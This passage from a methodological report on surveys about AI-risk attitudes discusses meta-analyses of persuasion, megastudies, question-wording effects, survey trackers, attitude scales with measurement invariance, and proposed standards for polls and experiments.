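| Both sides instead of one | 0.00 | −0.28 to 0.27 |

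The last row bears on AI Impacts' polls, in which counterarguments seemed to turn a rise into a fall. On other subjects, presenting the other side of the argument makes no difference on average but can make a message more or less persuasive in a particular study, so one pair of polls can't establish a rule. Similarly, a fearful article could easily be more persuasive than a hopeful one in one study and less persuasive than the same article in the next. These meta-analyses compare two forms of message, so a small difference between the forms doesn't mean that either is ineffective.

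Even when O'Keefe and Hoeken looked only at messages or audiences of a particular kind, 90 of 93 prediction intervals still included both positive and negative values. One of the two choices with a consistent advantage was giving more evidence rather than less. Its average effect was 0.23, with a prediction interval from 0.04 to 0.40.

A megastudy tests many messages at once on people from the same population, with the same outcome and one shared control group. Researchers can then compare messages without worrying that one team had a more attentive sample or asked a different question. Sharing a control group also saves money because it requires fewer participants. For one study in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), researchers planned eight treatment groups of 1,000 British adults and a control group of 2,000, or 10,000 people in total. On an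 evenly split question, that gives a margin of error of about 3.8 points for each treatment effect. Eight separate experiments with 1,000 people per group would need 16,000 people and give a margin of 4.4 points.

The messages also need to be comparable. *Do Health Messages Come from Mars or Venus?* reports a smaller experiment in which each person saw one of eleven health messages or a control message. The researchers took arguments from real public health campaigns, but gave all the messages the same structure and format so that differences in persuasiveness would come from the content.

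The highest-scoring message in a megastudy usually looks more effective than it is. Suppose eight messages all raise worry by exactly 5 points, and 1,000 people read each one. Because of chance, the highest-scoring message will appear to raise it by about 7 points. Researchers can correct for this by pulling extreme results towards the average or by testing that message again.

### Applying these results to AI polls

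No team appears to have published a multi-site replication, a many-design project or a megastudy on attitudes to AI risk in 2025 or 2026. In the closest projects, one team used its own materials in several countries. The experiments on AI regulation and autonomous drones did this and found mostly similar effects across countries. *Suspicious of AI?* varied how autonomous an AI seemed in shopping and banking scenarios to study conspiracy beliefs about AI, and repeated the shopping experiment in the United States and China.

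Some effects do not transfer between countries. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that making a chatbot more humanlike reliably led people to see it as more human, but that the effect on trust depended on culture, so a design that raised trust in one population could lower it in another. That result concerns trust in chatbots, not fear of AI, but it is a reason not to assume that the low variation between Many Labs samples applies to all attitudes to AI.

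Researchers who study attitudes to AI have also varied their designs more than their samples. *Contemporary AI attitude scale research* covers 51 studies of questionnaires that measure these attitudes. Of those studies, 27 developed a new questionnaire and only four used samples from more than one country. If designs cause most of the variation in results, every new questionnaire adds another source of disagreement, and researchers can't separate its effect from the effect of who answered it.

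The evidence from replication projects does not transfer directly to polls, because the projects measure effects, such as the difference between two experimental conditions, while polls measure levels, such as how worried people are. If a sample tends to worry too much, that bias mostly cancels out when conditions are compared, as it does in experiments on opt-in panels, but it remains in a poll's results. Samples can therefore show similar effects but differ widely in how worried they are. In *CompanionSim* (2026), for example, people in four countries rated chatbots, and Nigerians gave higher ratings than people in the other three before the researchers compared types of chatbot behaviour.

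A rough calculation for Americans in 2026 suggests how much samples and questions affect the percentages that surveys report. Roser's five surveys all recruited at random but asked different questions, and the share of people giving the negative answer ranged from 39% to 57%. The standard deviation between the surveys is about 9 points, and very little of it is due to chance. Four polls asked nearly the same question about whether AI is developing too fast but recruited in different ways, and got 60%, 63%, 64% and 71%. Their standard deviation is about 5 points, mostly because of YouGov's opt-in panel. The other three differ by little more than chance would produce.

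In these polls, changing the question matters about twice as much as changing the pollster, whereas in experiments the design matters about four times as much as the sample. Nine polls are too few to measure either ratio well, and the dates and answer options also varied. But the smaller ratio in the polls is consistent with the difference between effects and levels.

A change in question wording is an experimental treatment, so the results from Many Labs and Coppock and colleagues apply to wording effects. If those results hold for questions about AI, researchers can estimate a wording effect on a cheap panel and use it to interpret polls from higher-quality panels. Suppose a poll on a probability panel finds 40% support for a pause, and a poll on an opt-in panel, with different wording, finds 58%. If a split-ballot experiment on the opt-in panel shows that the second wording adds 10 points,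 then wording accounts for about 10 of the 18 points, and the other 8 must come from the samples, the dates or chance. This reasoning fails when bogus respondents create the wording effect, as they probably did in the puzzling pattern of acquiescence among people with postgraduate degrees.

The projects also can't rule out sampling as an explanation for the 15-point gap between Monmouth and Rethink Priorities in support for an FDA-style agency, because both figures are levels of support, not effects of a message or a change in wording.

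## Standards that would let results be added up

Teams that study attitudes to AI risk mostly write their own questions, recruit their own samples and decide for themselves how much to publish. When two results differ, readers often can't tell how much of the gap comes from real differences in opinion and how much from the method. Shared standards would help, but researchers disagree about whether to keep repeating one question or to ask about the same thing in many ways.

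### One fixed question or many

The General Social Survey (GSS) has tracked American opinion since 1972, mostly by repeating its questions word for word. Tom Smith, who ran it for many years, said, "The way to measure change is not to change the measure." Cowan, Hout and Perrett (2021), in *Updating A Time-Series of Survey Questions*, call this the first law of studying social change. Repeating the wording works because a constant bias cancels out when results are compared over time, as it does in experiments on opt-in panels. If a wording always adds 5 points to measured worry, the level is wrong but the trend is still accurate.

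If every pollster adopted that wording, though, every result would be 5 points too high, and the agreement between polls would look like confirmation. The bias can also change over time. People who answered a question about "AI" in 2021 had not yet seen ChatGPT, so the same words may bring different things to mind now. Under Smith's second law, researchers should change a constant question when it no longer measures the same thing.

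The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has tried both approaches in its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of American adults. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, describe a main survey that asked almost identical questions in 2021 and 2023, and a one-off supplement in 2023. The main survey avoids naming products such as GPT-3 so that its questions will still make sense years later. But AIMS uses various terms for the technology, including "robots/AIs", "LLMs" and "chatbots". Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, argue that this mixture makes the research more robust, because the technologies are diverse and people think about them in different ways.

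AIMS mostly uses different terms in different questions, which protects the survey from the quirks of any one term but prevents anyone from separating the effect of the term from the effect of the question. In the best comparison available, agreement with statements about protecting AI was 2.8 to 18.9 points higher when they specified "sentient" AI, meaning AI that can have positive and negative experiences. But the "sentient" versions were in the main survey and the others in the supplement, so the two groups of respondents also saw different questionnaires. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that concerns about the survey's length kept them from varying the framings systematically.

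The same surveys show that repeating a question exactly may not be enough. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI was 61.5% in the 2023 main survey and 69.5% in the supplement, which began within weeks. The 8-point gap is about twice the margin of error for the difference, and about twice the 3.8-point rise in the main survey since 2021. Anthis and colleagues suggest that the supplement's other questions, which focused more on risks to humans, may have contributed. Surveys that repeat a question therefore need to repeat the questions before it as well.

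The two approaches can be combined. Suppose a typical wording shifts the result 6 points from the average of all reasonable wordings, and each wording's effect stays the same from year to year. Averaging four wordings would halve the typical error to 3 points, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of wordings.

| Approach | Typical wording error in the level | Typical wording error in the change between two years |
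|---|---|---|
| The same single wording every year | 6 points | 0 |
| Four new wordings every year | 3 points | 4.2 points |
| The same four wordings every year, assigned at random | 3 points | 0 |

Dividing the sample among four wordings doubles the margin of error for each wording, but the overall average is just as precise because it still includes every respondent. Researchers could also tell when one wording had become dated, because its results would start to drift away from those of the other three.

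### Fixed cores, rotating modules and overlaps

Long-running surveys can include both old and new questions by dividing the questionnaire. The General Social Survey (GSS) repeats a core set of questions. *The GSS Replicating Core* lists the current core items separately from other repeated questions, such as those in the science module. Yale University and George Mason University do something similar in their climate surveys. The Yale Program on Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind April 2019* and *Climate Change in the American Mind November 2019* both have chapters on beliefs, emotions, perceived risks and personal engagement, but only the April report has a chapter on how Americans conceptualise global warming.

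A rotating module lets researchers ask about current events without disturbing the trend. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026) added a section on petrol prices and electric vehicles. The survey keeps its core questions consistent by defining global warming before asking respondents whether it is happening, according to a summary by the National Center for Science Education (2026). A survey on AI could define the technology the same way every year and use its module for events such as the Hugging Face break-in.

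Even a good set of core questions becomes outdated. The main GSS scale on abortion uses six questions written in 1965 about whether it should be legal in particular circumstances. By 2018, American lawmakers were arguing more about access, waiting periods and insurance, and about 40% of respondents gave the most permissive answer to every question, so the scale could not distinguish among them. Cowan and colleagues asked nine experts from different sides which topics would matter over the next decade, then had five survey specialists turn the replies into questions. They tested 20 questions on a national panel, chose 11, and dropped two of those after interviews in which people talked through their answers. The remaining nine went into the 2018 survey alongside the old scale.

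The fees for both groups came to about $17,500, assuming all nine experts also accepted $250 to comment on the draft. Cowan and colleagues think others could do it for less, because several experts said they would have worked for nothing and a cheaper pilot sample might have been enough. The method would suit surveys about AI, where people worried about extinction and people worried about surveillance could both say what a survey must cover.

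When a survey replaces an old wording, it can ask both versions for a time. Researchers can then correct for the jump:

linked figure = new-wording result − (new − old result in the overlap year)

Suppose the old wording gives 50% in the overlap year and the new one gives 54%. If the new wording gives 57% a year later, subtracting the 4-point difference gives a linked figure of 53%. Opinion has therefore risen by 3 points, not the 7 found by comparing 57% directly with 50%.

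The GSS did this when it removed gendered phrases from questions about free speech, such as whether "a man who admits he is a Communist" may speak in public. Morgan (2024), in *An Experiment on Gender-Neutral Wording Changes for the Free Expression Items*, reports that the survey randomly assigned half its sample to the old wordings and half to the new in 2021 and 2022, and again in 2024. The differences between wordings ranged from −6.3 to +3.4 points without a consistent pattern. Morgan recommended switching everyone to the new wordings in 2026 unless the 2024 data showed something unexpected.

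That was a reasonable decision, but the experiment could have missed a jump large enough to matter, because its margins of error ran from about 3 to 8 points. Tolerance of a speech against religion had been rising by only 0.4 points a year, so an undetected wording effect of 4 points would equal a decade of real change. The same uncertainty would matter less in a series on AI, because opinion on AI has sometimes moved by 10 points within a year.

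Overlaps also show whether old and new terms mean the same thing to everybody. Resources for the Future's *Climate Insights 2020* kept "global warming" after "climate change" became popular, citing studies in which respondents treated the terms as equivalent. But Schuldt, Roh and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionnaire Design Effects in Climate Change Surveys*, tested question wording and order on 2,041 Democrats and Republicans and suggest that questionnaire design may exaggerate the gap between the parties. Two terms can be equivalent on average and still differ for one group, so a survey series on AI should compare "AI" with "chatbots" or "AI agents" separately among users and non-users.

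### Present practice and GovAI's recommendations

The AI Survey Hub for Attitudes and Research Exchange (AI SHARE) is the broadest record of how researchers study opinion on AI. Purdue University researchers built the database with collaborators at other universities, and it contains 1,872 questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. In their review for GovAI, Dreksler and colleagues use it to describe common practice.

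| Practice | Share |
|---|---|
| Probability sample | 18% of 112 studies |
| Online sample with no quotas or weighting | 43% of 112 studies |
| "Don't know" option | 11% of questions |
| Several questions combined into one measure | 35% of surveys |
| Raw data available | 17% of publications |
| Codebook available | 16% of publications |

These figures mainly describe academics. Of the 189 surveys of the public in the database, 174 came from academic publications, so it offers little evidence about firms such as Pew and AP-NORC, which use probability panels. The database also ends before most of the polls that now make headlines. But academics run most of the experiments on AI risk, and if five in six publications don't share their data, other researchers can't combine the results properly. The database's questions also differ in what they measure, with 88% asking what people know or believe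 about AI and only 4% asking about emotions such as worry.

Dreksler and colleagues want governments and other funders to commit long-term money to high-quality trackers, and suggest adding AI questions to established projects such as the European Social Survey. They want researchers to use tested measures, offer "don't know" options, share data, review the literature systematically, and coordinate across countries. About 75% of the questions in the database were put only to people in the Global North, and fewer than 10% only to people in the Global South.

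Trackers often stop, which is a strong reason to fund them for the long term. A German project surveyed 1,000 people a month between 2020 and 2024, and a British government tracker covered AI only from 2019 to 2022. In the United States, Pew's annual question and the AIMS survey track attitudes, but neither is as frequent or detailed as the German project was. Dreksler and colleagues overlooked both when they reported in January 2025 that they knew of no US tracker.

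The advice on "don't know" options is more debatable, because Krosnick's evidence suggests that they let people with real opinions avoid thinking. Pollsters can offer the option to a random half of the sample rather than guess which side is right. The recommendations also don't settle which questions every survey should ask, and they call the practical benefits of existing attitude scales unclear.

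### Attitude scales

An attitude scale combines answers to several questions into one score. The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) has 20 statements, and *MAILS -- Meta AI Literacy Scale* (2023) gives "I think Artificial Intelligence is dangerous" as an example of the negative ones. Combining answers reduces noise. If any two questions on a scale have a correlation of r, the reliability of the average of k questions is:

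reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A reliability of 1 means a score has no random error. If the questions correlate with one another at 0.3, a single question has a reliability of 0.30, four combined have 0.63 and 20 combined have 0.90. Few national polls have room for 20 questions about AI, so four is more realistic.

A scale can be reliable and still not measure the attitude a researcher wants to study. *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025) calls the GAAIS too general to evaluate a specific kind of AI, and says that it and two other popular scales focus mainly on older systems for prediction and automated decisions. A high score on such a scale wouldn't show whether someone fears that AI agents will escape control.

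Combining questions that measure different things can also hide a relationship. Bullock and colleagues measured trust in government by averaging one question about trust with two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. The average had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI development (−0.05), while the trust question alone had a correlation of −0.28. People can distrust the government and still think it powerful enough to regulate AI, so the average mixed two constructs. Because they doubted that the questions belonged together, Bullock and colleagues rightly reported results for both versions.

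Comparing scores between groups requires measurement invariance, which means that people with the same attitude give the same answers whatever group they belong to. Researchers model each answer as:

answer = a + b × attitude + noise

The number b is how strongly the answer responds to the attitude, and a is the expected answer when the attitude score is zero. The weakest form of measurement invariance, configural invariance, requires only that the same questions belong together in every group. Metric invariance also requires b to be equal across groups, and scalar invariance requires a to be equal as well.

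Suppose people in two countries are equally worried about AI, with a true level of 6, and b is 0.5 in both. In one country a is 1, so the average answer is 4. In the other, the translators chose a milder word for "worried", which people agree with more readily. There a is 2 and the average answer is 5, so the second country looks more worried although it isn't. Comparisons within each country are still sound, because an extra point of worry raises the answer by half a point in both.

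Researchers test invariance by forcing the numbers to be equal across groups and checking whether the model then fits the answers noticeably worse. They usually measure fit with the comparative fit index, which runs from 0 to 1. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) applies the common rule that a change of no more than 0.01 is acceptable, and its scale passed every step of a comparison between men and women. Some researchers also test whether the noise is the same across groups. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025), a study of problematic AI use, describes doing this for gender and nationality.

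Answers are harder to compare between countries. In the nine-country survey on military AI, Jungherr and colleagues found that forcing b to be equal lowered the index by only 0.002, but forcing a to be equal lowered it by 0.015. The link they found between belief in AI's benefits and support for its military uses can therefore be compared between countries, but they advise caution in comparing average support.

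Other robustness checks can't replace this test. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI in 24 country samples, reran its models using only the measures with enough answers in every country, and its estimates hardly changed (a correlation of 0.994 with the originals). When it kept only the 16 samples whose fieldwork began in 2024, about 13% of the estimates changed sign. The study states that neither check shows that its questions mean the same thing in every language. Comparisons between survey waves need invariance too, because a question's *a* or *b* can shift as AI changes and the question becomes dated.

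### A standard for polls

Five rules would let readers compare polls from different organisations and still leave each pollster most of its questionnaire.

| Rule | Fault it addresses | Cost | Likely objector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask one shared core question for each construct | Headlines treat worry, perceived likelihood and policy support as the same thing | Space for about five questions | Firms that want to protect their own questions and trends |
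| Balance the wording | Acquiescence and one-sided premises inflate results | Longer questions | Campaign groups that commission polls |
| Disclose everything needed to repeat the poll | Readers can't tell why two results differ | Staff time, and care with respondents' privacy | Sponsors that keep unwelcome results private |
| Run a split-ballot test | Nobody knows how much the wording matters | Less precise results for each version | Small firms with small samples |
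| Overlap old and new wordings | A change of question looks like a change of opinion | Half the sample, for at least one wave | Editors who want a single figure |

The core questions should be existing ones where possible, so that new results can be compared with earlier ones. None is perfect, but pollsters could test the known weaknesses on part of the sample.

| Construct | Existing question to build on | Weakness to test |
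|---|---|---|
| Worry | YouGov's question on concern that AI will end the human race | Some people are concerned about any danger a poll names, including alien invasion |
| Perceived likelihood | Rethink Priorities' question on extinction within 10 and 50 years | People differ on what "moderately likely" means |
| Importance | The Argument's question on voters' top two issues | The ranking depends on which other issues people think of |
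| Balance of good and harm | Pew's question on concern and excitement | The middle answer may attract more mild optimists than mild pessimists |
| Policy support | Monmouth's question on an agency like the FDA | It mentions no cost |

Gallup or Quinnipiac might reasonably want to keep a question they have asked for years, and they could do so while adopting a shared one. Each could ask a random half of its sample the shared question and the other half its own, which would also measure how much the answers to the two questions differ.

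The AIMS supplement tested balanced wording directly by asking the same people whether they support and whether they oppose government regulation that slows down AI development. On a scale from 1 to 7, consistent answers would add up to 8. The averages were 4.90 for support and 3.40 for opposition, a total of 8.30. If acquiescence caused the extra 0.30, it raised each average by about 0.15 points, too little to explain the majority for regulation. Framing also had little effect. Support for a six-month pause was 69.1% when the question gave supporters' arguments and 65.9% when it gave critics' arguments.

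A campaign group that objects to publicising its opponents' case in a balanced question could still ask its preferred version of a random half of respondents, as long as it published both results. Pollsters should also test questions in interviews with a few people first. Such interviews led the GSS team to drop two confusing questions, but 38 of the 44 papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed involved no feedback from participants at the design stage.

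Besides the sponsor, dates, wording and weighting on Pew's list, pollsters should publish the whole questionnaire in order, any random variations, the number of people they excluded and why, the results they left out of the summary, and anonymised data. This is practical even for a long series. Yale Program on Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2022) is a public data file and codebook covering surveys from 2008 to 2022. Full disclosure would have shown whether Blue Rose assigned its two questions about optimism at random. Disclosure can't force a company to publish a poll it would rather hide, so registering polls before fieldwork would help, at least for groups that use polls to influence laws.

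A split-ballot test needs a large sample. The number of people required for each wording is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here d is the smallest difference the pollster wants to detect, and p is the share giving the answer. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a difference of 5 points on an evenly split question, n is about 1,570 per group. The median study that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed had 607 participants. Divided into two equal groups, a sample of that size is only large enough to detect a difference of about 11 points.

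Overlaps face the same limit, but pollsters can combine respondents from several waves. The Yale Program on Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2025) reports a wave of 1,146 adults. A survey of that size that gave half its respondents each wording could detect a difference of about 8 points between the two. Four such waves combined could detect a difference of about 4 points.

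Splitting a sample can accidentally produce groups that differ in age or other traits. The General Social Survey (GSS) has used split samples since 1973 to test wording, scales and the effect of context, according to its *Experimental Forms*. The GSS's *Assignment Error by Ballot and Form* describes a mistake in five GSS surveys between 2002 and 2018 that left the groups with different average ages. Pollsters should therefore compare the groups on age, education and similar traits before interpreting a difference in their answers.

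### A standard for experiments

Experiments need different rules, because researchers combine the size of their effects rather than the percentages they report.

| Rule | Fault it addresses | Cost | Likely objector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register the plan, with one main outcome | Researchers can emphasise whichever of many results is significant | Less freedom to pursue unexpected findings | Researchers doing exploratory work |
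| Test several messages or scenarios | One example stands in for a whole type | More material to write and check | Teams that have refined a single scenario |
| Check what people understood and assumed | A weak message or an unintended inference distorts the result | Extra questions | Researchers who fear that checks reveal the study's purpose |
| Ask again some weeks later | Effects measured at once may fade | Larger samples, and people who drop out | Campaigners who want quick answers |
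| State the smallest effect that would matter | Readers take "no significant effect" to mean no effect | Larger samples | Teams with small budgets |

Registration helps most when researchers say in advance which result they will treat as the main one. Hoes and Gilardi's long list of registered hypotheses still left room for chance findings. The AIMS team added a useful step by publishing predictions beforehand. The median forecaster expected 24.4% of Americans to support a ban on sentient AI, and 57.7% did. The published forecasts make it hard to dismiss that result as obvious in hindsight. Researchers who register their studies can still report unplanned findings, as long as they label them.

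Testing several scenarios matters most for combining results, because in the large replication projects effects varied about four times as much between designs as between samples. For autonomous AI, each scenario should also specify the action, stakes, human oversight, reversibility and human alternative. A team that has spent months on one scenario, and expects quick variations to be worse, can include its own version in the set so that readers can see whether its result is typical.

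Checks used to exclude people should come before the message. Questions about what people understood and assumed should come after the main outcome is measured, so they can't influence it. Researchers should report the results of those questions alongside the effect on everyone who took part.

Following people up is the most expensive rule. If a warning about AI raised worry by 5 points and faded as fast as the chatbot effect in Velez and colleagues' study, researchers would have to detect a 3-point effect after three weeks. That requires about 4,360 people per group, compared with 1,570 for a 5-point effect. If a quarter of them didn't return, the team would have to start with about 5,800 per group. Many academic teams can't afford that, so it makes sense to follow up only the few messages that work best.

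Measuring opinion both before and after the message saves money because it requires fewer respondents. *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* presents this design as an alternative to imprecise experiments that measure opinion only once. If r is the correlation between the two answers without any message, the required sample is multiplied by about 1 − r². Annenberg's panel had a correlation of 0.64 over about four months, which would cut the required sample from 1,570 people per group to about 930. Researchers have been reluctant to ask twice because the first question might change the answer to the second. They can test for that by skipping the first question for a random part of the sample.

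The smallest effect that matters depends on the decision. A campaign might not care about a shift of 1 point, while a researcher testing a theory might. Once researchers have set this threshold, they can show that an effect is too small to matter. A non-significant result alone doesn't show this. If the threshold is 5 points and the true effect is zero, they need about 1,710 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out an effect of 5 points or more in either direction.

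### One joint study

These standards would make future results easier to combine, but they can't explain why existing results conflict. A single study could test most of the remaining explanations by using every combination of wording, polling organisation and scenario.

Four organisations would take part, two with probability panels, one that interviews by telephone and one with an opt-in panel. All would ask the same questions in the same order and in the same fortnight, which removes differences in date and context. Each would randomly give half its respondents Monmouth's question about an FDA-style agency and the other half Rethink Priorities' version, the two wordings that produced the still-unexplained 15-point gap. The study would also compare two wordings of the question on the balance of good and harm, one with Monmouth's description of AI as "computers that can think for themselves"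 and one with a neutral definition.

Each organisation would need about 1,570 people per wording, or 3,140 in total, to detect a 5-point difference between wordings with 80% power. The four organisations together would need 12,560. That is fewer than the 18,123 people in Huber and colleagues' experiment on competition, though that experiment recruited everyone through Prolific, which is much cheaper than a telephone poll. With 1,570 people each, two organisations that used the same wording could also detect a 5-point difference between their results. A consistent difference of this kind is called a house effect.

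Suppose the telephone pollster finds 55% support with Monmouth's wording and 59% with Rethink Priorities', while the opt-in panel finds 64% and 68%. The wording then adds 4 points and the change of organisation adds 9, so together they account for 13 points of the 15-point gap. If the gap doesn't reappear at all, the most likely remaining causes are chance and events in early 2023, which no new study can recreate.

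The study would be less able to detect whether a wording matters more in one organisation than in another, as it might if bogus respondents agree with anything. With 1,570 people in each combination, it could detect a difference of about 7 points between two wording effects. Weighting would make all these comparisons less precise. If every sample had the same design effect as Annenberg's (1.68), each organisation would need about 2,640 people per wording to compensate, raising the total to about 21,100. Researchers could keep the smaller sample by weighting only the levels of support and not the wording effects, which vary little between samples.

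After the poll questions, each person would read one of 20 short scenarios about an AI agent doing a civilian job, such as ordering medicines for a hospital ward or approving refunds. A random half would read that a person approves each action, and the other half that nobody does. Everyone would rate how acceptable the arrangement is, then say how reliable and careful they had assumed the agent and its operator to be. If the effect of human approval varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 8 points, the same variation Huber and colleagues found between study designs, the study would estimate the average effect to within about 4 points either way. With 40 scenarios, that margin would narrow to about 3 points.

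In *How should we measure Americans' perceptions of socio-economic mobility?*, Swan, Chambers and colleagues (2017) compared their own wording with another team's in experiments with 2,167 people from Mechanical Turk. This is a precedent for testing rival wordings side by side, but only one of the two teams ran the comparison. In a joint study, the people who dispute each other's questions should agree on the wordings, the main outcomes and the analysis before anyone collects data. A team that has published none of the disputed polls should hold the results until all four organisations have finished. Persuading the pollsters may be the hardest part, because a company whose business depends on its accuracy could be publicly exposed as the outlier. Publishing the results under code names at first, and letting each firm choose whether to identify itself, would lower that risk while still showing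 how large the house effects are.
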